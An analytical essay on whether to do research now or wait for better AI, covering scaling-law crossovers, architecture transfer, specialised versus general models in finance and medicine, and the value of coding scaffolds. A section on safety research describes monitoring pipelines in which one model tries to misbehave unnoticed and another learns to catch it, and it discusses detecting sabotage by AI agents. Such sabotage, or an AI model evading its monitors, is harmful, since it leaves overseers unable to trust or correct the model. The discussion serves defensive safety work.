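Suppose people have done 50 units of work on a problem and AI will later do 5,000. In the additive model, where the two amounts are summed, 10% more human work now increases the total by about 0.1%. In the multiplicative model, where they are multiplied, it increases the result by 10%, however much the AI does. So a researcher who believes the additive model should mostly wait, while stronger AI gives one who believes the multiplicative model more reason to start now.

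A reader objected that supervising AI researchers won't be the main difficulty for long. The reader would rather that people who want AI to solve a particular problem work on scalable oversight, which would let everyone use stronger models on their own problems without more risk. Another participant answered that the fundamental research the reader wanted to postpone is needed to tell whether two ways of using a model are equally risky. Both favour doing something now, but they disagree about whether to study the problem itself or the supervision of AI.

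The multiplicative model fits the experience of one reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post, who reported in 2025 getting value from language models only on subjects where they almost knew the answer already, because they could then spot the convincing wrong answers that usually came first. Better models give fewer wrong answers. If a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof, the user needs even less knowledge to reject the bad ones, though knowing which theorem to prove may still require an expert.

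An experiment could show which model fits a given field better. Suppose that without AI, experts solve 10 problems a month and beginners solve 5, and that with AI, the beginners solve 50. With AI, the experts should solve about 55 if the contributions of AI and expertise add, and about 100 if they multiply. The result would apply only to that generation of AI, because a field could easily move from one model to the other as AI improves. Expertise multiplies AI's output while AI needs close direction, but it may add little or nothing once AI can choose its own problems and check its own answers.

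The multiplicative argument works best for expertise that a researcher will use soon. Someone who spends 2027 learning to judge AI-written proofs may get a lot out of the models of 2028. The argument is a much riskier reason to spend ten years learning to supervise models that don't yet exist.

### Time, information and practice

Some work doesn't get faster as AI improves. A study that follows patients for a year can't finish in less than a year, and a faster model doesn't help to persuade a parliament or build trust between two laboratories. Postponing this work delays the result by the length of the wait.

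It also weakens the case for postponing any work that has to come afterwards. Suppose a 24-month project consists of 12 months of following patients and 12 months of programming, at today's speed, that can't begin until the follow-up ends. With the assumed seven-month doubling time, tools will be about 3.3 times as fast by then, so the programming will take only about 3.7 months, even if the team doesn't change tools once it has started. Waiting a month before starting the project would shorten the programming by about ten days but delay the result by about 20 days, so the team should start at once.

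If the two halves of the project can overlap, each side of the argument is right about one of them. The team should enrol the patients now, because the follow-up can't wait, and leave the programming until month 7.5. If the team then uses the latest tools throughout, the programming takes four and a half months and finishes in month 12, just as the last patients complete the study.

Early attempts also show whether a project is worth doing. A researcher who expects AI to be able to build a system in a year might still spend two weeks on a rough version. If the data are useless or nobody wants the result, the researcher avoids both the wait and the later work. If the rough version works, the AI agents can start from a tested plan. Supporters of delay can accept this, because a two-week trial is close to the quick first answer that Vaintrob and colleagues recommend. The value of early trials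 is, however, a reason not to spend a year writing proposals without testing any of them.

Learning is harder to fit into the calculation because its value may have little to do with the project. Mollick calls it a trap to postpone something merely because AI will eventually do it, since people learn nothing by waiting. He adds that a project done for practice should involve more experiments and less polish than one done for its result. A student who spends six months writing a program that AI could write in an afternoon next year hasn't necessarily wasted the time, but might have learned as much from the first month.

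### A head start for safety research

The wait calculation is used to find the earliest finishing date or the least work, but safety research often has to meet a deadline. A method for detecting sabotage by AI agents has to be ready before companies give those agents important work, because a better method a year later wouldn't undo the damage done in the meantime. If the 24-month project in the table were meant to develop such a method, and companies planned to give the agents important work from month 14, a team that started now would finish two months early and one that waited would finish almost two months late.

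Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that researchers should start handing safety work to AI now. He admits that AI systems as good as the best human safety researchers will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The purpose is to stay at least a few months ahead, so that people can use each AI system, as soon as it exists, to make the next one safer.

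He distinguishes between automating a procedure that people have designed and automating the research itself, including the ideas. When he wrote, he thought AI could already do a lot of the first, but he was sceptical about the second. One of his main examples is monitoring, where one model writes tasks in which an agent could misbehave, another tries to misbehave without being noticed, and a third learns to catch it. Ideally, the team could plug in a new model on the day of its release and get better monitors without redesigning anything. Such a procedure gains from stronger models, even though each monitor it produces will soon be replaced.

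One argument for waiting is that a head start shrinks as tools improve. In the table's example, a team that starts 8.7 months before an equally good rival finishes only about three and a half months before it. If AI later works a hundred times as fast as today's researchers, it could repeat six months of their preparation in less than two days, so it may be better to leave that preparation until then.

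One reason to start now is that people may not be able to trust a later AI with the job. If a monitor is meant to detect whether a new model sabotages its work, they can't simply ask that model to build the monitor and accept the result. They need a check they already trust, either one that predates the model or one they can verify independently. The argument is much weaker for something like a convenient program for plotting the monitor's results, which could safely wait.

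Another answer is that organisations are slow to adopt new tools. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines AI making safety research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. Those two years would produce thirteen years' worth of research, but he thinks about half of the benefit might be lost to slow adoption, precautions, and work that is hard to speed up. He calls even this estimate of about six extra years quite optimistic.

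If building the software and gaining the experience in advance reduced that loss from a half to a third, it would be worth roughly two more years of research. Greenblatt's figures are guesses, and the reduction to a third is only an illustration. But the potential gain is large compared with the few months the preparation might take, and people can get it only if they prepare before the fast years begin.

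Waiting for the best possible tools and then sprinting before the deadline is also risky, because nobody knows when the deadline will be. A team that starts half a year too early does some work that AI could later have done with less effort, but one that starts half a year too late may have no safe system to do the work with. This difference justifies starting time-limited safety work earlier than the wait calculation alone would suggest, but it is no reason to hurry a project whose result will be just as useful a year later.

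## Does an advantage at small scale survive at large scale?

A team that starts now will usually test its method on models far smaller than the ones people will use it with. If the method's advantage shrinks as models grow, larger models will make the method unnecessary. If the advantage grows, the method may be valuable even if early results are disappointing. The team can't tell these cases apart by comparing the method with alternatives at only one model size.

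### Two fitted lines and where they cross

Researchers usually train each method with several amounts of computation and fit a scaling law to each set of results. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the law error = a × C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation, is a straight line whose height depends on a and whose steepness depends on α. If two methods have the same exponent, their lines are parallel, and the better method's error is lower by the same percentage at every scale. Lines with different exponents cross, and the amount of computation at which they cross is called the crossover.

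Suppose method A has an error of 3.0 × C^(−0.05) and method B has 3.3 × C^(−0.06), with C in multiples of the smallest run. B's error is 10% higher in that run and still 5% higher with a hundred times the computation. The two are equal when

C^0.01 = 3.3 / 3.0 = 1.1, so C = 1.1^100 ≈ 14,000

If B's exponent is 0.055 instead, the power becomes 200 and the crossover moves to about 190 million.

| B's exponent | B overtakes A at C of about | Operations, if the smallest run takes 10^18 |
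|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 570 | 5.7 × 10^20 |
| 0.060 | 14,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 0.055 | 190 million | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 0.050 | never | – |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the budget of a notable model in 2023. With an exponent of 0.060, B would be about level with A at that budget, but with 0.055 it would need nearly 15,000 times as much computation to catch up. Whether B is worth pursuing therefore depends on a difference of 0.005 in the exponent.

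Small experiments rarely measure exponents that precisely. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other random choices. If each method has five runs, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from C = 1 to C = 100, that variation gives the difference between the exponents a standard error of about 0.003. Within one standard error, the crossover could be anywhere from C = 1,500 to C = 800,000, even if each method's error in its smallest run is exactly right.

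### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before the transformer, many of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data, with texts of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A comparison on short sentences would therefore have shown little difference. But Kaplan and colleagues compared networks with equal numbers of parameters, not equal computation, so their result doesn't show at what amount of computation, if any, one type overtakes the other.

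Gundlach and colleagues compared them by computation, using transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. Their formula adds a floor to the scaling law:

error = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the floor, the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. With E set to 1.9, α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050 isn't comparable, because their formula has no floor. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

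This result helps to explain an older estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) inferred from historical models that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of roughly 20,000 in about a decade. In small models, all the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together cut it by a factor of only 7.9. Undoing four of the transformer's later improvements changed its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the benefit of those improvements hardly grows with scale.

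Extending the fitted lines to the 2023 budget raised the total saving to a factor of 3,360. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and dividing computation better between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The factor of 3.7 comes from a mistake in an earlier scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most additional computation into larger models and relatively little into more data. Later researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the old advice wastes only about 7% of the computation at 10^18 operations, but at the 2023 budget it requires 3.7 times as much as necessary. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments were mostly too small to reveal the problem.

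The factor of 3,360 is uncertain because it comes from extending the lines by nearly five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, it falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have looked for them. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress across that range, so this conclusion is more secure than the exact factor.

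### Equal hours instead of equal operations

Counting operations ignores how fast a computer can carry them out. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, therefore give each method the same number of hours on the same hardware. They measure how many tokens per second a model can train on with an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. If the speed is v and the budget is h hours, the model trains on

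tokens = 3,600 × v × h

The budgets are 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 hours. A laboratory can train on other hardware, since the number of tokens is already fixed.

Stanić and colleagues used this method to compare a GPT-style transformer with a "quasi-LSTM", which drops some of the LSTM's dependence on earlier steps so that more of it can run in parallel. In their small configuration, an ordinary LSTM processed about 1,500 tokens per second, the quasi-LSTM 11,000 and the transformer 55,000. They measured error by perplexity per byte of text, the exponential of the loss per byte, so lower is better.

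| Hours | Transformer | Quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.262 | 2.518 |
| 12 | 2.197 | 2.463 |
| 24 | 2.146 | 2.361 |
| 48 | 2.087 | 2.280 |
| 96 | 2.032 | 2.215 |

The quasi-LSTM was behind throughout but improved faster, and Stanić and colleagues projected a crossover at roughly 50,000 hours, more than 500 times their longest run. The projection depends on their choice of formula, in which perplexity falls linearly with the logarithm of time. The usual scaling law, fitted to the loss in the same ten runs, gives exponents of about 0.050 and 0.056 and a crossover at around 40 billion hours. Both formulas match the measurements to within about 1%, so we can't tell from these runs which projection is better.

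They also report that the quasi-LSTM outperforms the transformer at equal numbers of operations above about 2 × 10^18, but their tables contradict this. The transformer scored better with 1.5 × 10^18 operations (2.197) than the quasi-LSTM did with 2.4 × 10^18 (2.215; lower is better).

Gundlach and colleagues found that a recurrent network improved more slowly with scale than a transformer, while Stanić and colleagues found that theirs improved faster. The first network was a plain single-layer LSTM, and the second had four to twelve layers and took most of its other parts from the transformer. The slope measured for one recurrent design is therefore weak evidence about the slope for another.

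More data helps with the choice of formula but doesn't remove the problem. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to inexpensive training runs and used them to predict 112 expensive ones. The best general formula was wrong by 0.6% on average, and a widely used older one by about 2.3%. In the worked example, B gains about 2.3% on A with every tenfold increase in computation, so an error of that size in the comparison would move the crossover by a factor of ten.

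### Changes to the transformer

Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer, most of which were never widely adopted. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of them in one code base. The baseline was a standard transformer with 223 million parameters. Where they could, they kept either the parameter count or the computation of each version about equal to the baseline's, and they trained nearly all versions with the same settings. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

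Most modifications made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small changes, changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, and methods first developed in the same code base. The last group suggests that some published gains depend on details of the code.

Using the same settings for every design may have put unusual ones at a disadvantage. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

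The study used only one size of baseline, so it tests whether gains carry over to new code and new tasks, but not whether they hold at larger scale. One ranking did change with longer training. A modification called mixture of softmaxes was behind the baseline after an eighth of the training steps, with a loss of 2.227, but finished ahead, with a loss of 1.821 against the baseline's 1.838. However, it also ran more than a third slower.

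In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten model designs at different sizes, training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, scored higher than the standard transformer on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, only at the two smallest sizes.

| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
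|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16–19 million parameters) | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7–1.0 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2–2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 |

When Tay and colleagues plotted training performance against computation, the standard transformer had the steepest slope of all the designs. But a method with a shallower slope can still be useful for years if it loses its advantage slowly. Transformers with gated units, a small change to the layers between the attention steps, had a slope of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the standard transformer. Their lead in loss shrank from 0.12 at the tiny size to nothing at the largest. Developers adopted gated units anyway, and they are now part of the ordinary baseline.

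A single bad run can also make a slope misleading. The Switch Transformer, which sends each token through only part of the network, had one of the lowest slopes, 0.23. Its largest version did worse than the next one down, and Tay and colleagues warned that they had scaled that version poorly. Gundlach and colleagues now credit the Switch Transformer's family of designs, called mixture of experts, with halving the computation needed.

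The newest large comparison gives less reason for pessimism about scale, but not about published improvements. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Across three random seeds, the baseline's average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes appeared to help. However, 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and only two changes passed a stricter threshold that allows for this.

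One of those two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. The other, Softpick, fell from first place to sixth. Seven promising changes completed training at the larger size and still beat the baseline, but their order at 1.2 billion parameters didn't predict their order at 3 billion. There was only one baseline run at the larger size, but an unusually bad run is unlikely to explain the gains, because even the smallest, 0.93 points, is more than four times the standard deviation measured at 1.2 billion. The experiment suggests that a small test is better for finding changes that help than for choosing the best of them.

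Training methods can lose their advantage in the same way. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed that their methods were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, the best were 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Part of the claimed advantage had come from comparing tuned new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW.

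### A test that a small laboratory can afford

A small laboratory can run a useful version of these experiments if it trains both methods itself at several sizes. It can't simply compare its own exponent with a published one, because exponents depend on the text and the tokeniser. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for transformers, and an earlier study with different data and a different tokeniser found 0.154.

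The baseline should be the best current method. Gundlach and colleagues project that as budgets grow, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts model over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Someone who used the LSTM as a baseline would attribute the growing advantage to mixture of experts, when it comes from the underlying transformer. The baseline should also include other improvements already in use, since gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the savings from separate changes, they got a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

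Both methods need equal tuning at every size. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) at each of 11 model sizes, using short runs with 5% of the recommended data. They then fitted a curve to predict the best rate for any size. The eight short runs together took less than half the computation of one full run. *ArchSpace* (2026), a protocol for testing new designs, uses less computation by reusing the baseline's best settings for the new method. This is reasonable if the two are similar, but otherwise it favours the baseline. Tuning can change the slope of the line as well as its height. When *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) applied scaling laws to particle physics, better-tuned settings and more data led to a different rule for dividing computation between model size and data than an earlier study had found.

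ArchSpace uses five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The largest run takes about 69% of the total, so the four smaller runs together use less than half as much compute as the largest. A wide range of budgets is more useful than many runs close together. Spreading five runs over a factor of 10,000 instead of 100 halves the standard error of the slope, while achieving the same reduction within the narrower range would take four times as many runs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used a much larger grid, with seven model sizes and five amounts of data, or 35 combinations, for each design.

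The slopes then need error bars. Olmo Hybrid gets them by bootstrapping, which means randomly drawing as many results as the original set contains, with repeats allowed, and fitting the law again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the exponents form the interval. A laboratory can also calculate the crossover in each repetition and report a range instead of a single number. If many repetitions give no crossover, the laboratory should report that too.

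Bootstrapping doesn't detect bad tuning or the wrong formula. Gundlach and colleagues reported intervals no wider than ±0.001, but they expected larger errors from tuning, the data and the assumed floor. A good safeguard is to predict the result of the largest run from the smaller ones before training it. If two formulas fit the small runs equally well but only one predicts the large run, there is some reason to prefer that formula.

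All this can be done on modest hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU. The five Languini budgets add up to 186 GPU-hours per method, so running two methods with three seeds each would take about 12 days on four consumer GPUs, not counting tuning.

A clearly steeper slope is a reason to continue even if the new method is still behind. If the slopes are equal and the new method has a lower error, it reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. With an exponent of 0.05, a 10% lower error is equivalent to about 8.2 times the computation, since (1/0.9)^20 ≈ 8.2. If the new method is ahead but has a shallower slope, how long it stays useful depends on how soon its users will reach the crossover.

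### Where the test fails

Some methods stop working at a certain size with no sign of it in the trend at smaller sizes. HybridNorm improved the model with 1.2 billion parameters, but training broke down at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way its design amplifies signals in deeper networks. They didn't retune it, so different settings might have prevented the failure. A laboratory that can't afford the larger run can at least check whether a method has a known cause of failure like this one.

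A small test can also measure the wrong thing. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the function that divides attention between tokens with a sigmoid, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but the average test score fell by 16 points. A scaling law fitted to the loss alone would not have shown most of the damage.

Researchers often can't test the ability itself, because small models don't have it. Stanić and colleagues chose perplexity partly because many standard tests are too difficult for small models. Suppose a method cuts the error rate of each step in a 50-step calculation by a tenth. In a small model, this might raise the accuracy of each step from 80% to 82%, and the whole calculation would almost never come out right. In a large model, it might raise the accuracy of each step from 98% to 98.2%, and the success rate of the whole calculation would go from 36% to 40%. The small laboratory could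 measure single steps instead, but it would have to assume that making the steps more accurate also improves the whole calculation.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a model learns from its own successful attempts. If it makes 64 attempts at each problem and 1% of attempts succeed, it will have at least one success on about 47% of the problems. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, that falls to 0.6%. Two training methods may then look equally useless in a small model even though one is much better in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their study and suggest it may have scale-dependent effects of its own.

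A laboratory can avoid some of this by starting from a larger open model that already sometimes succeeds, and varying only the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The slope would show how the method's results change as that computation increases. To find out whether the method also works better with stronger starting models, the laboratory would have to repeat the experiment on several of them.

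## Do general models absorb specialised systems?

Scaling experiments compare methods that one laboratory can train. People who build a system for a particular field usually also compete with a general model they can't train themselves, which another company built using far more computation. This competition is best documented in finance and medicine, because researchers there have run both kinds of model on the same public tests.

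### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced a language model with 50 billion parameters. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was trained on 512 GPUs for about 53 days, on slightly more financial text than general text. *FinGPT* (2023), which proposes a cheaper alternative, puts the cost at $2.67 million. That figure covers only the final training run, not staff, failed attempts or the decades Bloomberg spent collecting documents.

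Wu and colleagues thought earlier specialised models had shown that general models could not replace specialised ones, and at first their own results supported this view. On five public financial tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters. But they had not tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about two weeks before BloombergGPT was announced.

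*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did so a few months later. The last row of the table gives accuracy, and the other rows give F1, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Task | Best other model in Bloomberg's test | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
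|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 53 | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Facts in headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4's average was 78.7, about 16 points above BloombergGPT's. BloombergGPT had therefore lost its lead over the best general model on these tests before Bloomberg announced it, though nobody measured this until some months later. The test sentences in the first two rows were not exactly the same, because Bloomberg had randomly selected its own, but that can't explain a 35-point gap. Bloomberg also used twelve tests of its own, on which Li and colleagues could not run GPT-4.

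The financial text may still have helped BloombergGPT. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training computation at roughly a hundred times BloombergGPT's, so the two models differ in much more than their training data. BloombergGPT clearly outperformed models closer to its size on four of the five tasks.

The narrowest systems, however, did best on two of the tasks, as the last column of the table shows. A conditional random field, a statistical method that predates large language models, was best at finding names. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general news. Li and colleagues found that another small model beat GPT-4 by 56 to 47 at identifying relations between companies and people in official filings. In 2023, the expensive, broad financial model had already lost its purpose while narrower systems still led on these two tasks. Much stronger general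 models have replaced GPT-4 since, so those leads may have disappeared too.

### Med-PaLM and Medprompt

Medicine had a longer contest, mostly over MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Date | System | Kind | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM (Google) | Medical | 67.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 with five worked examples | General | 81.4% |
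| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | Medical | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | General, with a scaffold | 90.2% |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini (Google) | Medical, with web search | 91.1% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | General | 96.0% |

Each medical model lost first place within about six months. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) credits Med-PaLM 2's gains to a better underlying general model as well as to medical training and prompting. The original Med-PaLM's medical adaptation seems to have added nothing on this exam, since Flan-PaLM, the general model it was built on, had scored 67.6%. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that plain GPT-4 then beat Flan-PaLM on all but one medical dataset.

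Google's medical training may have helped more with written answers, whose quality an exam score doesn't measure. Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

Medprompt is a scaffold that a group mainly at Microsoft built around GPT-4. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe three steps:

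- For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a training set and puts them in the prompt.
- Each of these comes with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The program throws away any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
- GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 calls to the model per question and reasoning examples written by clinicians. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the clinicians' examples and 86.9% with examples it wrote itself. Nori and colleagues kept a fifth of the questions hidden until the end to check that they hadn't just fitted the method to the test, and the method did slightly better on the hidden questions.

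Only the training questions in Medprompt are about medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.1 points on the medical tests and 7.3 points on exams in other subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. At least for the time being, using a general model more skilfully had worked better than specialising one.

Ten months later the scaffold was mostly unnecessary too. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which scored its 96.0% when given only the question. Adding five worked examples lowered the score. Voting over several answers still helped on every test, at a higher price, so one of the scaffold's three steps remained useful. Memorised questions probably don't explain the result, because o1-preview also scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, compared with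 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

### Medical models in 2026

Recent studies have tested whether medical training improves a given model and whether the improved model beats the best general one, two questions that are easy to confuse.

Medical training still improves small models. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared Google's Gemma 3 with its medical version, MedGemma, using the same prompts and settings. Both models had 4 billion parameters. MedGemma scored 53.3%, 6.8 points higher than Gemma 3. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt did not significantly improve either model. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusion of a review of medical studies. MedGemma did better from memory but had no significant advantage when both models received source material. The results may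 differ because MedMeta's sources contained most of what the models needed.

Specialised medical models rarely beat the best general models on text. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on recent clinical cases, and general models consistently did better, led by GPT-5.2 with 39.2%. MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version scored 5.9%. A newer general model can overtake medically trained ones even at small sizes. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training had improved two models by about 17% and 20% over their starting points, but a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters had the best average of all. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that the models in such comparisons also differ in age and size, so the results can't show that medical training is ineffective.

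Images are an exception. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks. Its 4-billion-parameter version also cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. Languages other than English may be another exception. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text. The training made one of them win about 3.5 times as often as before against a 24-billion-parameter general model. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the small model usually wins.

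Researchers disagree most about the tools that doctors use. OpenEvidence, a service built on language models and medical literature, answers more than a million questions a day from US physicians. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) stated their conclusion in the title *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. One reviewer, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, thought the first version had fundamental design flaws, but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests.

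Feng, Patel and colleagues got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to real questions in their own specialty, without naming the systems. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. The general models could search the web, so they weren't limited to what they had learned in training.

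OpenEvidence supplied those questions and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an account, and fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, an independent set. The lead therefore looks real but is probably smaller than the headline figure. Feng and colleagues contrast their result with a study in which 12 physicians rated general models higher on questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service. Each kind of tool did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. The journalist Simon Spichak notes that independent evaluations are scarce and that there is little data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

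### Do prompts and scaffolds add less as models improve?

A chain-of-thought prompt asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Li and colleagues found that, on questions about company finances, this prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 15 points, from 48.6% to 63.9%, and that of GPT-4, the stronger model, by 9 points, from 68.8% to 78.0%. But it removed about 30% of each model's mistakes, so a smaller gain in points may only mean that the model had fewer mistakes to correct.

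The later decline went further for chain-of-thought prompts. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found much smaller gains than researchers had reported in 2022. It attributes this to training, since newer models reason in steps without being asked. OpenAI advises against such prompts for o1. The instruction became unnecessary because step-by-step reasoning worked well enough for developers to train their models to do it.

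Scaffolds for programming have a longer record. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, which a model solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives a model little more than a command line, while AI companies usually report scores with their own, richer scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results for both kinds of scaffold.

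| Model | Minimal scaffold | Company's own scaffold | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 | 18% |

The gain in points fell by more than half over three generations, but the share of failures removed fell much less. Settings differed between the runs, so these figures are only a rough guide. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another scaffold, OpenHands, beat the minimal scaffold by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with a stronger model. If the stronger model is Claude Sonnet 4, as the collected scores imply, the share of failures removed also fell, from 29% to 16%.

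Small differences may also be due to chance. To check for this, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) repeated runs with nothing changed ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The study ran seven models in a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running the same scaffold again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

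The averages hid some real effects. OpenCode scored 14 points higher than the minimal scaffold with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set. With Qwen3.8-27B, it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. A developer who tests a scaffold on one model can therefore be wrong about whether it helps or hurts another.

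*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached a similar result with three models and 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a model solved a task, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. But Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, so a scaffold can still be worth building to reduce token use after it has stopped improving results.

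The best evidence that scaffolds still matter comes from longer, less defined work. Hu and colleagues tested ten models in two scaffolds on three kinds of task. On ordinary software repairs, the richer scaffold mostly made up for weak models. When the task was to write a whole program or use an unfamiliar code library, it helped the stronger models instead, because weak models couldn't handle the extra options.

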